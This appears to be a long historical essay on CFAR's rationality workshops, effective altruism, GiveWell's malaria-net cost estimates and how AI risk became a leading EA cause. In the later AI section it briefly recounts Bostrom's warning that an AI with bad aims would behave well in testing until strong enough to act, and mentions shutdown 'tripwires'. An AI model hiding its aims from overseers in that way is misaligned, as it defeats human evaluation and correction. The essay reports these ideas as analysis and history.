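The pandemic stopped the workshops. In *How is it going with CFAR?*, staff described themselves as on sabbatical, reading and considering what to do next. They ran experimental workshops in Prague in 2022 and later a small one at a summer camp. Kingsley (2025) wrote in *June 2025 Experimental Mini-Workshop* that the small workshop made the team want to do more. Full workshops returned in California in November 2025 and near Austin in January 2026, at $2,000 to $5,000 depending on income. Salamon advised people with a history of mania or psychosis not to come, because activities such as meditation retreats and CFAR workshops may set off an episode.

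About two-thirds of the workshop material is old. The instructors now work very part-time, whereas their predecessors often worked more than 60 hours a week. The new CFAR no longer asks for money or sacrifice by saying it will help with AI, and Salamon would rather close the organization than do that again. In June 2026 Kingsley and pregreene, in *Upcoming CFAR Workshop*, announced another workshop for 30 September to 4 October in the Bay Area.

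### Whether the training works

People who attend CFAR workshops report that their lives improve, but there is very little evidence that they get better at working out what is true.

CFAR itself made the most careful attempt to find out. Its *2015 Longitudinal Study* (Keys, 2015) surveyed people about a week before they attended a workshop between February 2014 and April 2015, and again about a year later. Of the 196 who filled in the first survey, 135 completed the second. Their average age was about 27. The study had no control group, because that would have meant finding people who wanted to come and keeping them away for a year.

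Keys measured changes in standard deviations, written *d*. A *d* of 0.3 would move a participant from the 50th percentile of the original group to the 62nd.

| Measure | Change (*d*) | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Effective approaches to projects | 0.45 | Yes |
| Emotions help more than they hinder | 0.41 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with work or study | 0.36 | Yes |
| Feeling less stuck in life | 0.31 | Yes |
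| Conscientiousness | 0.24 | Yes |
| Happiness | 0.19 | Yes |
| Reasoning puzzle | 0.19 | No |
| Social support | 0.11 | No |
| Income | 0.05 | No |
| Hours worked | −0.10 | No |

Every significant change in the table is in how people rated themselves. Keys recognized that a workshop that teaches people to plan for obstacles also teaches them that "I plan for obstacles" is the good answer. He advised putting less weight on that result and on the one about emotions, which are the two largest effects in the study.

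Income and working hours, where self-flattery is harder, did not change. However, a year may be too short to affect income, and longer hours were never clearly the goal.

In the reasoning puzzle, Jack is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married and George is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person? The answer is yes, because if Anne is married, she is looking at George, and if she isn't, Jack is looking at her. Most people answer that it's impossible to tell. Before the workshop 34% got it right, and afterwards 43% did, but different halves of the sample answered each time and a gap of that size could easily be chance. Keys also tested three other biases and couldn't detect them in this group even before the workshop, so the study was too weak to show an improvement in reasoning if there was one.

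Keys checked several ways the gains might be false. If the 61 people who dropped out had not changed at all, the true effects would be 69% of the reported ones. When he followed up with the last two groups until 88% had replied, the overall effect stayed the same. People who answered after 15 months had improved no more than those who answered after six, which counts against the gains simply being young people growing up. This comparison does not address whether people signed up when their lives were going badly and would have recovered anyway. Keys asked five colleagues about that. On average, they thought participants arrived when their lives were going slightly better than usual, but all five stressed that they were guessing.

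In 2012, CFAR ran a randomised trial with about 50 people and found gains in emotional stability and in confidence about solving problems. Keys warned that measuring many outcomes in a small sample is liable to produce false positives. Both gains reappeared in his larger study, though they were small.

The benefit may come from the retreat more than from the techniques. Salamon says that many guests told her they had made friends there for the first time since college, and that staff designed the workshops with this in mind. Keys found no significant rise in social support, which is a little surprising if many guests made friends. In *My experience of the 2025 CFAR Workshop* (2026), a participant guessed that a local group working through the materials might get 20% of the benefit, without the emotional connection.

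In the 2024 LessWrong census, seven of the 19 respondents (37%) who had taken at least one CFAR class said they felt very comfortable with goal factoring, compared with 11% of everyone else. This suggests that CFAR taught some people its own technique. But people who already like such techniques are more likely to go to CFAR. A reader pointed this out to the census organiser, who added a warning about it.

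The organiser also tried some objective tests. He calculated Brier scores for six questions from the 2023 census, such as whether the Dow Jones index would rise by July 2024. He also hid a consistency check in the 2024 census, which asked respondents for the dollar value of a month of LessWrong, the dollar value of five IQ points, the IQ loss they would accept to keep using chatbots, and the value of LessWrong compared with chatbots. The last three answers imply a second dollar value for LessWrong, which would match the first if the respondent were perfectly consistent.

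| Group | Mean Brier score, 2023 | Median mismatch between the two values, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone who answered | 0.213 (80 people) | 33-fold (73) |
| Read nearly all the Sequences | 0.212 (35) | 38-fold (36) |
| Over five years in the community | 0.202 (39) | 21-fold (36) |
| Regular meetup attendees | 0.214 (12) | 42-fold (17) |

Reading the Sequences made no visible difference to the forecasts, and the group as a whole did only somewhat better than if everyone had answered 50% to every question. The best forecaster had read less than a quarter of the Sequences, and the worst had read nearly all of them. Six questions are far too few to rank anyone, and the loop is unfair in places, since the first extra IQ point may be worth more than the fifth one. Even so, a community that had found a powerful way of training judgement would probably have had better results.

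One result was more encouraging. The organiser asked half the respondents for the probability of certain new tariffs and, separately, of certain budget cuts. He asked the other half for the probability of both together, which can't exceed that of either one. Overall, respondents made the classic error of rating both together as more likely than one alone, giving 26% for both and 23% for the cuts. Those who had read nearly all the Sequences avoided it, giving 19% for both and 23% for the cuts. However, both gaps are about the size that chance alone would produce.

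Individual members have kept better records. Scott Alexander has published yearly lists of predictions since 2014 and graded them in public, and his results have usually been close to calibrated. Members who publicly grade their own predictions are probably not typical, though.

In *Comment reply*, Salamon wrote that CFAR had made less progress than one might have hoped towards an art of rationality that helps with hard problems such as AI risk, and she suspected that it had hit the same obstacles as many other self-help movements. A commenter replied that CFAR had got quite far and that its surroundings were part of the trouble. Teaching people to reason takes quick and reliable feedback. AI safety offers very little, since someone who predicts what superintelligence will do may wait decades to learn whether they were right.

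### Living together

Members also applied the idea that habits can be examined and replaced to how they lived. From the early 2010s, people in Berkeley and elsewhere rented large houses together, which lowered their rent and let them discuss ideas such as probability at home. In the worldwide census, 19% of respondents lived with roommates. A housemate could also be a member's colleague, landlord and former partner, so falling out with one person could disrupt several parts of a member's life at once. A few groups broke away altogether, and former members of some say that "debugging" sessions, in which people probed each other's minds for faults, became abusive.

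Members took the same approach to love, asking which arrangement suited the people in it rather than assuming monogamy, and trying to agree on the terms openly. Even so, 55.1% of census respondents preferred monogamy, while 20.4% preferred polyamory. Fewer than 6% had more than one partner at the time.

Rationalists also missed some of what religion provides. Almost four in five census respondents were atheists, but most had grown up in families that were at least mildly religious. In 2011 Raymond Arnold, a LessWrong member in New York, organised the first Secular Solstice, an evening of songs and speeches in which the lights go down and later come back up. The songs are about science, death and a future that people will have to make for themselves. By 2024, 23% of respondents had been to one.

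The largest gatherings are now at Lighthaven, a former inn. Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit that runs LessWrong, began acquiring it in late 2022. Lighthaven hosts a reading group for the Sequences; LessOnline, a festival for bloggers and their readers; and Inkhaven, a residency for people who want to write every day. Most members live too far away to attend. Astral Codex Ten's *Meetups Everywhere Spring 2026* lists gatherings around the world, with advice for hosts such as passing round a sign-up sheet and planning the next meeting during the first.

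### From better decisions to utilitarian ethics

The practices and utilitarianism both treat choices as quantities to estimate and improve. A calibrated person assigns probabilities to what may happen. A person who practices goal factoring asks whether they could get the same good with less time, money or effort. CFAR also taught a class called Units of Exchange, on how to measure things like time and money on one scale. To someone who reasons this way every day about errands and gym memberships, it seems odd to stop when a decision affects other people's lives.

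In the Sequences, Yudkowsky described a survey in which people offered about $80 to save 2,000 birds from oil ponds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. He thought they were responding to a mental image of one oily bird, and that anyone who really cared about birds should multiply the value of saving one by the number saved. In 2007 he asked whether it would be worse for one person to be tortured for fifty years or for an unimaginably large number of people each to get a speck of dust in the eye. He answered that the specks would be worse. Many readers were appalled, and some took the example as a reason to distrust this kind of multiplication.

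The usual argument for consistent numbers is that inconsistent people lose out. Someone who would pay $10 to swap a guitar for a camera, $10 to swap the camera for a tent and $10 to swap the tent for the guitar ends up with the same guitar and $30 less. To avoid such losses, people need consistent preferences, and under some further assumptions about risk they must act as if maximising an expected value. But the argument doesn't determine what they should value, so even a miser can meet its requirements. Utilitarianism also requires the view that a stranger's well-being counts as much as your own, which practice with probabilities cannot establish.

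Yudkowsky also set limits on the arithmetic. In 2008 he argued that people should keep to rules against killing and cheating even when their own calculations favour breaking them, because people are good at inventing noble reasons for grabbing power. This is an argument from calibration, since feeling sure that the end justifies the means is poor evidence if people who feel that way are usually wrong.

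## Effective altruism begins with charity calculations, 2006–2014

While Yudkowsky was telling his readers to use arithmetic in moral decisions, two other groups were applying it to charity. One consisted of friends in American finance who wanted to give money away but couldn't find out which charities achieved anything. The other consisted of students and young philosophers at Oxford who had read an essay by the Australian philosopher Peter Singer and agreed with it.

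### Singer's argument

In *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, Singer (1972) wrote about refugees from East Bengal, now Bangladesh. Poverty, a cyclone and a civil war had made at least nine million people destitute. Keeping them alive for a year would cost an estimated £464 million, but the world had given about £65 million. Singer argued from three premises that people in rich countries ought to give far more.

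1. Suffering and death from lack of food, shelter and medical care are bad.
2. If we can prevent something bad without sacrificing "anything of comparable moral importance", we ought to do it.
3. People in rich countries can prevent such suffering by giving to relief funds, and what they would give up matters much less.

It follows that they ought to give, and that they do wrong if they don't. Singer supported premise 2 with an example. If you walk past a shallow pond and see a child drowning, you ought to wade in, even though your clothes will get muddy.

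The principle makes no exception for distance, so a stranger in Bengal has the same claim to your help as a neighbour's child. It also makes no exception when millions of others could help. You are just as obliged to save the child when other people are standing around the pond doing nothing. Singer considered the objection that £5 from everyone would be enough, so nobody has to give more. That would be right if everyone gave £5, but they don't, so a larger gift prevents suffering that £5 would not.

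Premise 2, the strong version of the principle, requires you to keep giving until another pound would cause you or your family as much suffering as it relieves, which would leave you nearly as poor as the refugees. Singer also offered a moderate version: prevent something *very* bad if you can do so without giving up anything morally significant. This lets you stop much sooner, but it still rules out buying new clothes just to look smart. Singer believed the strong version but offered the moderate one because he thought nobody could deny it, and because even that would shrink or end the consumer society. The philosopher John Arthur pointed out that a person could sincerely think dressing well was morally significant, and in a later postscript Singer agreed that this made the moderate version too easy to escape.

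The essay has less on where the money should go. In its postscript, Singer favored whatever type of aid works best. He also saw a serious case for refusing aid to countries that would not slow their population growth, because he expected worse famines later. World population has since more than doubled, while deaths from famine have fallen. Donors who withheld aid for this reason would probably have let people die to prevent famines that did not happen.

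### From the essay to a movement

GiveWell began outside philosophy, with a group of friends in finance who started researching charities in their spare time in 2006. According to GiveWell, they couldn't find out from donor guides or the charities themselves how much good a donation did. Two of them, Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, left their jobs in 2007 to do the research full time and publish it for free. Charity guides at the time were mainly concerned with overheads, but a charity with low overheads may still be delivering something useless, so Karnofsky and Hassenfeld asked how many lives a programme saved or improved per dollar.

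Toby Ord and William MacAskill read Singer's essay at Oxford and were persuaded by it, according to an interview in The New Republic's *What Happened to Effective Altruism?*. In 2009 they launched Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least 10% of their income to highly effective charities. Ord went further and promised to live on about £20,000 a year. In a 2026 newspaper column, *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz*, Singer recalls talking to the students, who found that some charities were hundreds of times as effective as others and put their research online.

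Ten per cent is far less than Singer's strong principle requires of a well-paid professional. But someone earning $60,000 can keep giving that share for decades, and if saving a life costs $5,500, their $6,000 would save about one child a year.

In 2011 MacAskill and Benjamin Todd founded 80,000 Hours, named after the number of hours in a career of 40 hours a week, 50 weeks a year, for 40 years. Its best-known early idea was earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job to donate much of the income. Suppose a graduate can work for a charity, or work at a bank and give away $100,000 a year. If she chooses the bank, someone nearly as good will probably take the charity job, and her donations will save about 18 lives a year at $5,500 each. The banker she displaced would probably have given much less.

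The sum leaves out any harm the bank does and the chance that she will adopt her colleagues' habits and stop giving. By 2015, 80,000 Hours was recommending earning to give as a long-term plan for only a small share of its readers, partly because many of the organisations it favoured needed good staff more than money. The idea's most famous follower was Sam Bankman-Fried, who made billions in cryptocurrency before a jury convicted him of fraud.

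The movement still had no name in October 2011, when, according to Quillette's *How Effective Altruism Lost Its Way* (2023), MacAskill emailed the 80,000 Hours team to complain that "do-gooder", the word they were using, was terrible. More than a dozen people tried combining words such as "effective", "efficient" and "rational" with "altruism". Giving What We Can and 80,000 Hours were setting up a joint parent body at the time, and their members voted to call it the Centre for Effective Altruism. People in the movement soon began calling themselves effective altruists.

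### Scale, neglectedness and tractability

GiveWell mostly compared programmes for the world's poor. Someone choosing between malaria, prison reform and factory farming needs a rougher test. Effective altruists ask about a problem's scale (how much good it would do to solve it), its tractability (how far extra effort would go towards solving it) and its neglectedness (how little others are already spending). In the version that 80,000 Hours popularised, each factor has units:

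good done / extra dollar = (good done / % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved / % more resources) × (% more resources / extra dollar)

The fractions on the right are scale, tractability and neglectedness, in that order. Their inner units cancel, so their product is the good done by one extra dollar. Here is the calculation for two imaginary diseases.

| | Disease A | Disease B |
|---|---|---|
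| Deaths a year | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Current spending a year | $2 billion | $50 million |
| Scale: lives saved per 1% of the problem solved | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Tractability: % solved per 1% more resources | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Neglectedness: % more resources per extra $1 million | 0.05 | 2 |
| Lives saved per extra $1 million | 100 | 400 |

Disease A kills ten times as many people as disease B, but an extra million dollars does four times as much good against disease B because so few people are working on it.

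The formula holds only for small increases, and it misleads when a project achieves nothing until it has a lot of money, such as a bridge that is useless half-built. People often can't measure the factors, so they score them by judgement, which makes it easy to rate a problem highly for being neglected when others have left it alone because it's hopeless. The scale of a problem also depends on whose interests count. Counting animals makes factory farming an enormous problem, and counting future generations, as many effective altruists later did, makes extinction one too.

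The word "extra" also matters because saving one more life can cost more than the average. In an example from GiveWell (2021), spending $1 million on nets in the worst-hit areas saves 200 lives, and spending the next $2 million where malaria is rarer saves 250. The average cost is about $6,700 per life, but a donor who gives after the first million has been spent pays $8,000 per life.

### What malaria nets buy

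The Against Malaria Foundation buys insecticide-treated nets, and local partners hand them out. GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation*, which explains a $96 million grant from December 2024, follows $1 million spent in Nigeria through these steps:

| Step | Best guess | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of reaching one child under five | $20.20 | 49,500 children reached |
| Share who would have slept under a net anyway | 22% | 38,500 extra children protected |
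| Years of protection | 1.2 | 46,000 child-years |
| Children who die of malaria each year | 0.68% | 315 expected deaths |
| Reduction in those deaths | 55% | 170 deaths averted |

That is about $5,900 for each child's life. GiveWell compares nets with other programmes using a common unit, roughly the value of doubling one poor person's spending for a year. It counts a young child's life as 116 units, a moral judgement that no trial can produce. On this scale, half the benefit of nets comes from saving young children's lives, 20% from saving older people's lives, and 30% from the higher earnings of children who escape malaria.

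GiveWell then raises the total by 53% for benefits and drawbacks it hasn't modelled, and takes off 4% for risks particular to the charity and 15% in case other funders would have paid. It estimates that the nets do 15 times as much good as giving poor families the same amount in cash, at about $4,300 per life saved. The least certain input is the malaria death rate. Raising it from 0.34% to 1.02%, the two ends of GiveWell's middle range, raises the result from 7 times cash to 22 times.

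GiveWell puts the Against Malaria Foundation's average cost per life saved from 2022 to 2024 at $5,500, rounded up, with nets at $6 each. GiveWell's largest grant ever, described in its *Against Malaria Foundation* (2026), puts $276 million into nets for the Democratic Republic of the Congo and should avert 67,000 deaths, at about $4,100 each. Older estimates were much lower. One early GiveWell review gave a range of $182 to $1,126 per death averted. Another put the figure at just under $2,300 and explained that lower estimates were too optimistic because they assumed that nets could go only to small children, when most campaigns cover whole households.

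The movement's totals can be used to check the cost of saving a life. In his column, Singer reports that donors have given more than $2.6 billion to the organisations GiveWell recommends, and that these donations will save an estimated 340,000 lives, or roughly one life per $7,600. But GiveWell attributes those lives to only about $1.4 billion of the money, the part that went to its current Top Charities, which lowers the figure to about $4,100 per life.

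Many of the programs funded by the remaining $1.2 billion had aims other than preventing deaths. GiveWell's *Metrics Report 2025* lists spending on iron supplements, family planning and raising poor people's incomes, for example. A newer tally, GiveWell (2019, updated October 2026), gives higher totals of over $3.5 billion directed by September 2026 and over 430,000 deaths averted by funds from 2009 through 2025. Those figures cover different periods, so dividing them would not give a meaningful cost per death averted. All these counts of deaths averted are also estimates from models like the one above, and nobody can identify a particular child who would have died.

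### How far effective altruism is utilitarian

Singer leaned towards utilitarianism but wrote his essay for anyone who accepted its premises, and he let readers decide what was morally significant. MacAskill also kept his definition of effective altruism broad, though he provisionally took "good" to mean everyone's well-being, counted equally.

A utilitarian would add that you must do as much good as you can, and that you may break a promise or violate someone's rights whenever that produces more good overall. MacAskill's definition includes neither claim. It doesn't require anyone to give a particular amount, and it allows side constraints, which are limits on what you may do even for a good end. A Catholic who pledges 10% of her income and follows GiveWell's advice reasons much like a utilitarian about that tenth, and can follow her church's teaching in the rest of her life.

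In the 2019 EA Survey, about 80% of respondents leaned towards consequentialism, and most of them chose utilitarianism specifically. In the 2024 LessWrong census, 62% leaned towards consequentialism. A convinced utilitarian can accept side constraints only as rules that usually lead to good outcomes, and may feel entitled to break them when the stakes look high enough. MacAskill's definition allows for other moral views, but it is not evidence that many effective altruists hold them.

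### Early objections

Many philosophers think Singer's conclusion is too demanding to be true. Singer replied that how people usually judge one another doesn't affect whether he was right, and that custom shapes what seems possible. Where giving 5% counts as very generous, giving half sounds absurd. This explains why his demand feels excessive, but it doesn't show that the demand is reasonable. Someone can reasonably reject premise 2 if she is more confident that she is morally allowed to keep her savings than that the premise is true. The objection doesn't apply to the pledge or MacAskill's definition, because neither asks people to give until it hurts. But the definition also gives no grounds for criticising a rich person who gives nothing.

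Pirate Wires' *Misanthropic Altruism* (2026) complains that effective altruists treat loving your daughter more than a stranger as an evolutionary defect. Singer's argument about distance doesn't address this, since a daughter matters to her parents for reasons other than distance. He accepted that life may go better when people look after themselves first, but thought extreme evils such as starvation override this. The complaint is fair against Singer, but it doesn't apply to people who give away a tenth of their income and spend the rest on their families.

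Bernard Williams, a British philosopher, raised a different problem for utilitarians in 1973. George, a chemist who opposes chemical weapons, needs work and hears of a job developing them. If he refuses, a keener chemist will take the job and do more damage. A utilitarian would tell George to accept. Williams thought this advice attacked George's integrity because it treated the commitments that make him who he is as one more item in a sum.

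Earning to give can put people in George's position, since it relies on the same reasoning that someone else would otherwise take the job. MacAskill and Todd later advised against careers that do serious direct harm, even for the sake of donations, and 80,000 Hours tells readers to consider whether a job suits them. That answers the charge that an effective altruist must take George's job, but it doesn't fully answer Williams, because a person who asks of every major choice which option does the most good still treats her own projects as inputs to a calculation.

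The objection that stung effective altruists most was political. In a 2015 review of MacAskill's book *Doing Good Better*, the Oxford philosopher Amia Srinivasan argued that they ask what one person can do with some spare money and leave alone the institutions that make other people poor. Trade rules, debt, war and exploitation hardly figured in their calculations. She also doubted that a method built around individual choices could guide people who need to act together.

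The philosopher Brian Berkey replied in 2018 that nothing in effective altruism rules out changing institutions. If politics does more good per dollar, effective altruists should fund it. Suppose a $1 million campaign has a 5% chance of persuading a government to spend an extra $100 million on nets. Its expected value is $5 million of nets, five times what the $1 million would buy directly. Singer had already written in 1972 that people should campaign as well as give.

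This argument defends the principle well, but it is a weaker defence of what early effective altruists did. They preferred programmes with trial evidence, and nobody can run a trial on a change in world trade rules. The 5% in the example is a guess. Many in the movement distrusted such guesses about politics but later accepted much vaguer ones about AI, so the difficulty of measurement can't be the whole explanation.

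Private giving might also lead governments to spend less. Singer thought the opposite more likely, since a government whose citizens gave nothing would conclude that they didn't care. His confidence looks less justified now. GiveWell tries to quantify such cutbacks with its 15% deduction in Nigeria. In Congo, where it will supply about two-thirds of the money for nets, GiveWell admits that it doesn't know whether other funders will cut back.

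Other critics doubted that anyone could measure what aid achieves. The economist Angus Deaton argued that a programme that works in one place may fail in another, and that foreign money can make governments less answerable to their own people. GiveWell has a good reply to the first point. Its *The Research behind Our $276 Million Grant for Malaria Nets in DRC* compares Congolese households that lived near each other on opposite sides of a province border, where only one side had recently received nets. It found that net campaigns reduced malaria infections and child deaths, and GiveWell hired an outside researcher to repeat the analysis.

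GiveWell also criticizes its own estimates. Its *Progress on Issues We Identified During Top Charities Red Teaming* (2025) follows up on mistakes such as failing to account for people who would have received the same help from another source. GiveWell (2017) acknowledges that such calculations have many limitations and also weighs a charity's track record and the strength of the evidence. The evidence that nets save lives is strong, but the cost per life saved is much less certain. For the Congo grant, GiveWell's middle range runs from 5.4 to 20.8 times its benchmark, and the lower end is below the 6 times it normally requires. Deaton's worry about governments is harder to answer, because counting nets and child deaths won't show whether a health ministry has stopped listening to voters.

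## How AI risk became a leading cause of effective altruism, 2012–2022

GiveWell's founders first heard the case for worrying about AI in 2007, the year they began comparing charities full time. Michael Vassar and Carl Shulman, who both later worked for Yudkowsky's institute, told one of the founders, Holden Karnofsky, that preventing human extinction was the most promising way to do good, and that AI was an especially important threat. Karnofsky enjoyed their style of argument but distrusted their conclusions. He recalled in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* (2016) that when he tried the arguments on friends, most of them thought the arguments "seem crazy in a way that's hard to refute explicitly". By 2016 he had come to accept the arguments and was helping to decide how Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna gave away their fortune.

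### Shared readers and conferences

The two communities shared many readers. LessWrong held a contest for the best article on efficient charity in late 2010. .impact's *The 2015 Survey of Effective Altruists* found that LessWrong was the most common way respondents had first heard of effective altruism, at 20%.

People also met at the Singularity Summit, the institute's yearly conference. In a blog post, GiveWell (2010), Karnofsky recommended the conference to donors and wrote that AI carried enormous risks and benefits, but that the institute was not a strong choice for their money. The following year he discussed AI risk at length with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. In the transcript, GiveWell (2011), Tallinn asks for research on "tripwires", hidden mechanisms that would shut an AI down if it misbehaved. Karnofsky thought that some of the institute's work was like "trying to design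 Facebook before the Internet was in use".

### Karnofsky's critique

In May 2012 Karnofsky explained on LessWrong why GiveWell would not recommend the Singularity Institute. His post, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*, raised three objections to the institute's theory.

Karnofsky's first objection was that nobody should trust a "Friendly" AI. Even if the institute built one and 100 of the world's best-qualified people checked a proof that its aims were good, he put the chance of disaster above 90%. He thought the proof might contain a mistake, the programmers might have chosen the wrong aims, or the machine might misunderstand the world, and nobody would have run an experiment to find out.

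Karnofsky also thought the institute had overlooked a safer design, which he called a tool. Google Maps, for example, works out the best route and displays it, and the driver decides whether to follow it. An agent would work out the route and then drive the car. Nearly all existing software worked as a tool, so he expected very capable AI to work that way too, and he found no published argument from the institute that it couldn't.

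His last objection was that the institute's scenario required too many specific things to happen. He argued that better tools might change the world so much before superintelligence arrived that any theory written in 2012 would be useless. He thought there was a more than 90% chance that the distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly aims would turn out to be irrelevant, or close to it.

Karnofsky criticised the organisation just as harshly, saying that it had few endorsements from experts and few achievements, and that its supporters credited it with superior rationality on little evidence. Someone had stolen $118,803 from it in 2009, when its annual budget was $541,080. He concluded that the institute's work would most likely make no difference, and that if it did, it would make extinction more likely. But he called reducing the risk of extinction a fairly promising cause, and planned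 to look into it.

The institute took the criticism well. Its new director, Luke Muehlhauser, agreed that most of the complaints were either correct or ones it had never clearly answered. He wrote in the comments on the post that when he phoned the institute's advisers, most told him nobody there had ever asked for their advice. Yudkowsky replied that making a tool safe was not much easier than making an agent safe, because most ways of getting the mathematics wrong would be deadly in either case. A systems administrator replied that he routinely wrote programs that answered a question and, once they did so reliably, let them act on the answer without asking him. Companies later built AI agents for much the same reason. Karnofsky's doubts about untested theory have held up better, as the institute never produced a complete theory of Friendly AI.

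### How he changed his mind

In 2012 Karnofsky had assumed that an important topic would have experts, and that if they ignored the institute, they probably had good counterarguments they weren't bothering to state. In 2013 he moved to San Francisco and met people who worked on machine learning. Most of their colleagues had no counterarguments; they either had not thought about the question or feared looking unserious.

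In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who ran the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, set out the argument for an intelligence explosion. He also warned that good behaviour in the laboratory would prove little, because a weak AI with bad aims would have reason to behave well until it was strong enough to act on them. Karnofsky had skimmed the book before publication and expected AI researchers to ignore or pan it, because its message was so close to what the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had been saying for years. But public figures praised it, and Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, agreed that giving machines the right aims was a real problem. Karnofsky found none of the published criticisms compelling, and saw no AI researcher use his own argument about tools.

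In early 2015, a conference organised by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangerous technologies, convinced Holden Karnofsky that there were no hidden counterarguments to the case for AI risk. Elon Musk then gave the institute $10 million for research, and for a while Karnofsky worried that the cause was no longer neglected. Open Philanthropy helped to fund the research anyway. In 2016 he called AI risk an outstanding opportunity for donors, and in September he announced his change of mind in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*. The following year Open Philanthropy made a grant to OpenAI.

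Karnofsky also cited progress in reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for results, because it made agents look easier to build than tools. He added that the institute was better run. He had also got to know more effective altruists, and shared a house with Nick Beckstead, who had worked for Bostrom. He thought his social circle had played a relatively minor part, but people are poor judges of what influences them. He had mainly discovered that the experts had no good reply to the argument, which removed a reason to doubt it but didn't show that it was true.

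By 2015, AI risk had become a topic at the movement's conferences. Bostrom gave a talk called *Astronomical stakes* at EA Global in San Francisco that year. Dylan Matthews, a Vox journalist and effective altruist who attended, complained afterward that a movement about global poverty was turning into one about computer science.

### What members thought

Matthews was describing the start of a slow change. The table gives the share of EA Survey respondents who called each cause a top priority.

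| Survey | Global poverty or health | AI risk |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 37% | under 10% |
| 2017 | 41% | 16% |
| 2024 | 30% | 35% |

The samples differed each time, and people could name more than one top priority, but the trend toward AI is clear. The share who wanted no effective altruist resources to go to AI fell from about 16% in the first two surveys to 6% in 2017, according to the EA Forum. Poverty was still the highest-rated cause overall in Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020*, although its average rating had fallen steadily since 2015.

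The ranking of causes also depends on how they are grouped. *EA Survey 2019 Series* (Dullaghan, 2020) found that poverty was the largest single cause, but when respondents had to choose one broad area, the largest share, 41%, chose the long-term future and catastrophic risks. In the same survey, 42% had changed their main cause since joining. Of those, 57% had moved away from global poverty and 54% had moved towards the long-term future. So members were changing their minds as well as being replaced by newcomers with different views.

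In 2017, 62.7% of Bay Area respondents put AI at or near the top of their priorities, compared with 44.6% of respondents elsewhere. Bay Area respondents made up 3.7% of the sample but 9.6% of those who called AI the top priority.

The biggest divide over priorities is between highly engaged and less engaged members of the movement. In *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization*, Pedersen and Moss asked respondents to divide the movement's resources between broad areas. Those who called themselves highly engaged gave 38.9% to longtermist causes and 29.6% to causes that help people in the near term. The less engaged gave 29.7% and 45.8%. Engagement predicted people's priorities better than age, gender or ethnicity did. People may come to care about AI as they learn more, but those who prefer malaria nets may also drift away, or donate from an ordinary job without considering themselves engaged.

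Global health remained a leading cause alongside AI, however. In 2024 about 70% of respondents placed each of the two at or near the top. Open Philanthropy had also deliberately divided its money among several moral outlooks.

### Astronomical waste

Vassar and Shulman gave Karnofsky an essay by Bostrom, *Astronomical Waste* (2003). It begins with starlight falling on empty space. An advanced civilisation could use that energy to support people living good lives, so each moment before it spreads through space means that some people who could have lived never will.

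Bostrom estimates the loss for the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, and takes it to contain 10¹³ stars. A computer built around a star might perform 10⁴² operations a second. A human brain needs 10¹⁷ or fewer, so each star could run 10²⁵ simulated human minds at once:

10¹³ stars × 10²⁵ minds per star = 10³⁸ minds

If a life lasts about a century, each century of delay means 10³⁸ fewer lives, or roughly 10²⁹ fewer for each second of delay. For readers who doubt that a computer could have experiences, Bostrom repeats the calculation with 10¹⁰ biological humans around each star and still finds a loss of more than ten trillion lives a second.

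Bostrom concludes that a utilitarian should accept almost any delay in technology that makes survival more likely, because galaxies last for billions of years. If the usable future is a billion years long, raising the chance of reaching it by one percentage point is worth a delay of ten million years, which is longer than any technology policy could cause. He therefore reduces utilitarian ethics to one maxim, "Minimize existential risk!"

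The numbers come from speculative engineering, but the conclusion would hold even if they were wrong by a factor of a trillion. It depends much more on two moral premises: that a possible person's happiness counts as much as an actual person's, and that happiness in a billion years counts as much as happiness now. Bostrom coined the phrase "astronomical waste" for the loss from delay, but effective altruists now mostly use it for the loss from extinction, according to the wiki entry *Astronomical waste*.

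### Longtermism and Ord's estimates

The Oxford philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill developed the idea in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, which they first circulated in 2019. They claim that in today's most important decisions, any option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, meaning everything after about the next century. If they are right, someone with a billion dollars to give should first consider how the gift would affect people living more than a century from now.

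In "The Case for Strong Longtermism", Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill argue that the future could contain vastly more people than the present, and that we can act now to improve it. In one example, they suppose that there is a 0.1% chance that AI causes a catastrophe as bad as extinction in the next century, and that $1 billion of careful spending would prevent 1% of such catastrophes. The spending would then lower the risk by one in 100,000. On their smallest estimate the future holds 10¹⁴ lives, so each $100 would do as much good as saving 100 people. If malaria nets save one life per $5,500, $100 spent on them saves about 0.02 lives. Greaves and MacAskill add that when the stakes are this high, and helping the future violates nobody's rights, people ought to do it.

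Toby Ord, a co-founder of Giving What We Can, thought the danger was far greater than 0.1%. In *The Precipice* (2020) he put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at 1 in 6. He estimated the risk from AI whose aims conflict with ours at 1 in 10, from engineered pandemics at 1 in 30, and from nuclear war and climate change at about 1 in 1,000 each. For AI, he started with the roughly even odds experts gave to machines outperforming humans at almost everything within the century, then judged how likely humans would be to keep control. He warned that any of his estimates could easily be off by a factor of three.

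Others have produced similar totals. Participants at a 2008 Oxford conference on catastrophic risk gave a median estimate of 19% for the chance of human extinction by 2100. But people who attend such conferences are already worried, and there is no record of past extinctions of technological species to check their estimates against.

### Thorstad's model

David Thorstad, a philosopher then at the Oxford institute that Greaves directed, argued in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022) that reducing a risk is often no more valuable when the risk is higher, though most people assume it is. He built on a model by Ord and Thomas Adamczewski, and published a later version of the paper as *High risk, low reward* (2023).

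Suppose each century of human life is worth *v*, and in each century there is the same chance *r* of extinction. Humanity gets the value of a century only if it survives that century. The expected value of the future is then

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

At a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth only four centuries. At 0.1% it is worth 999.

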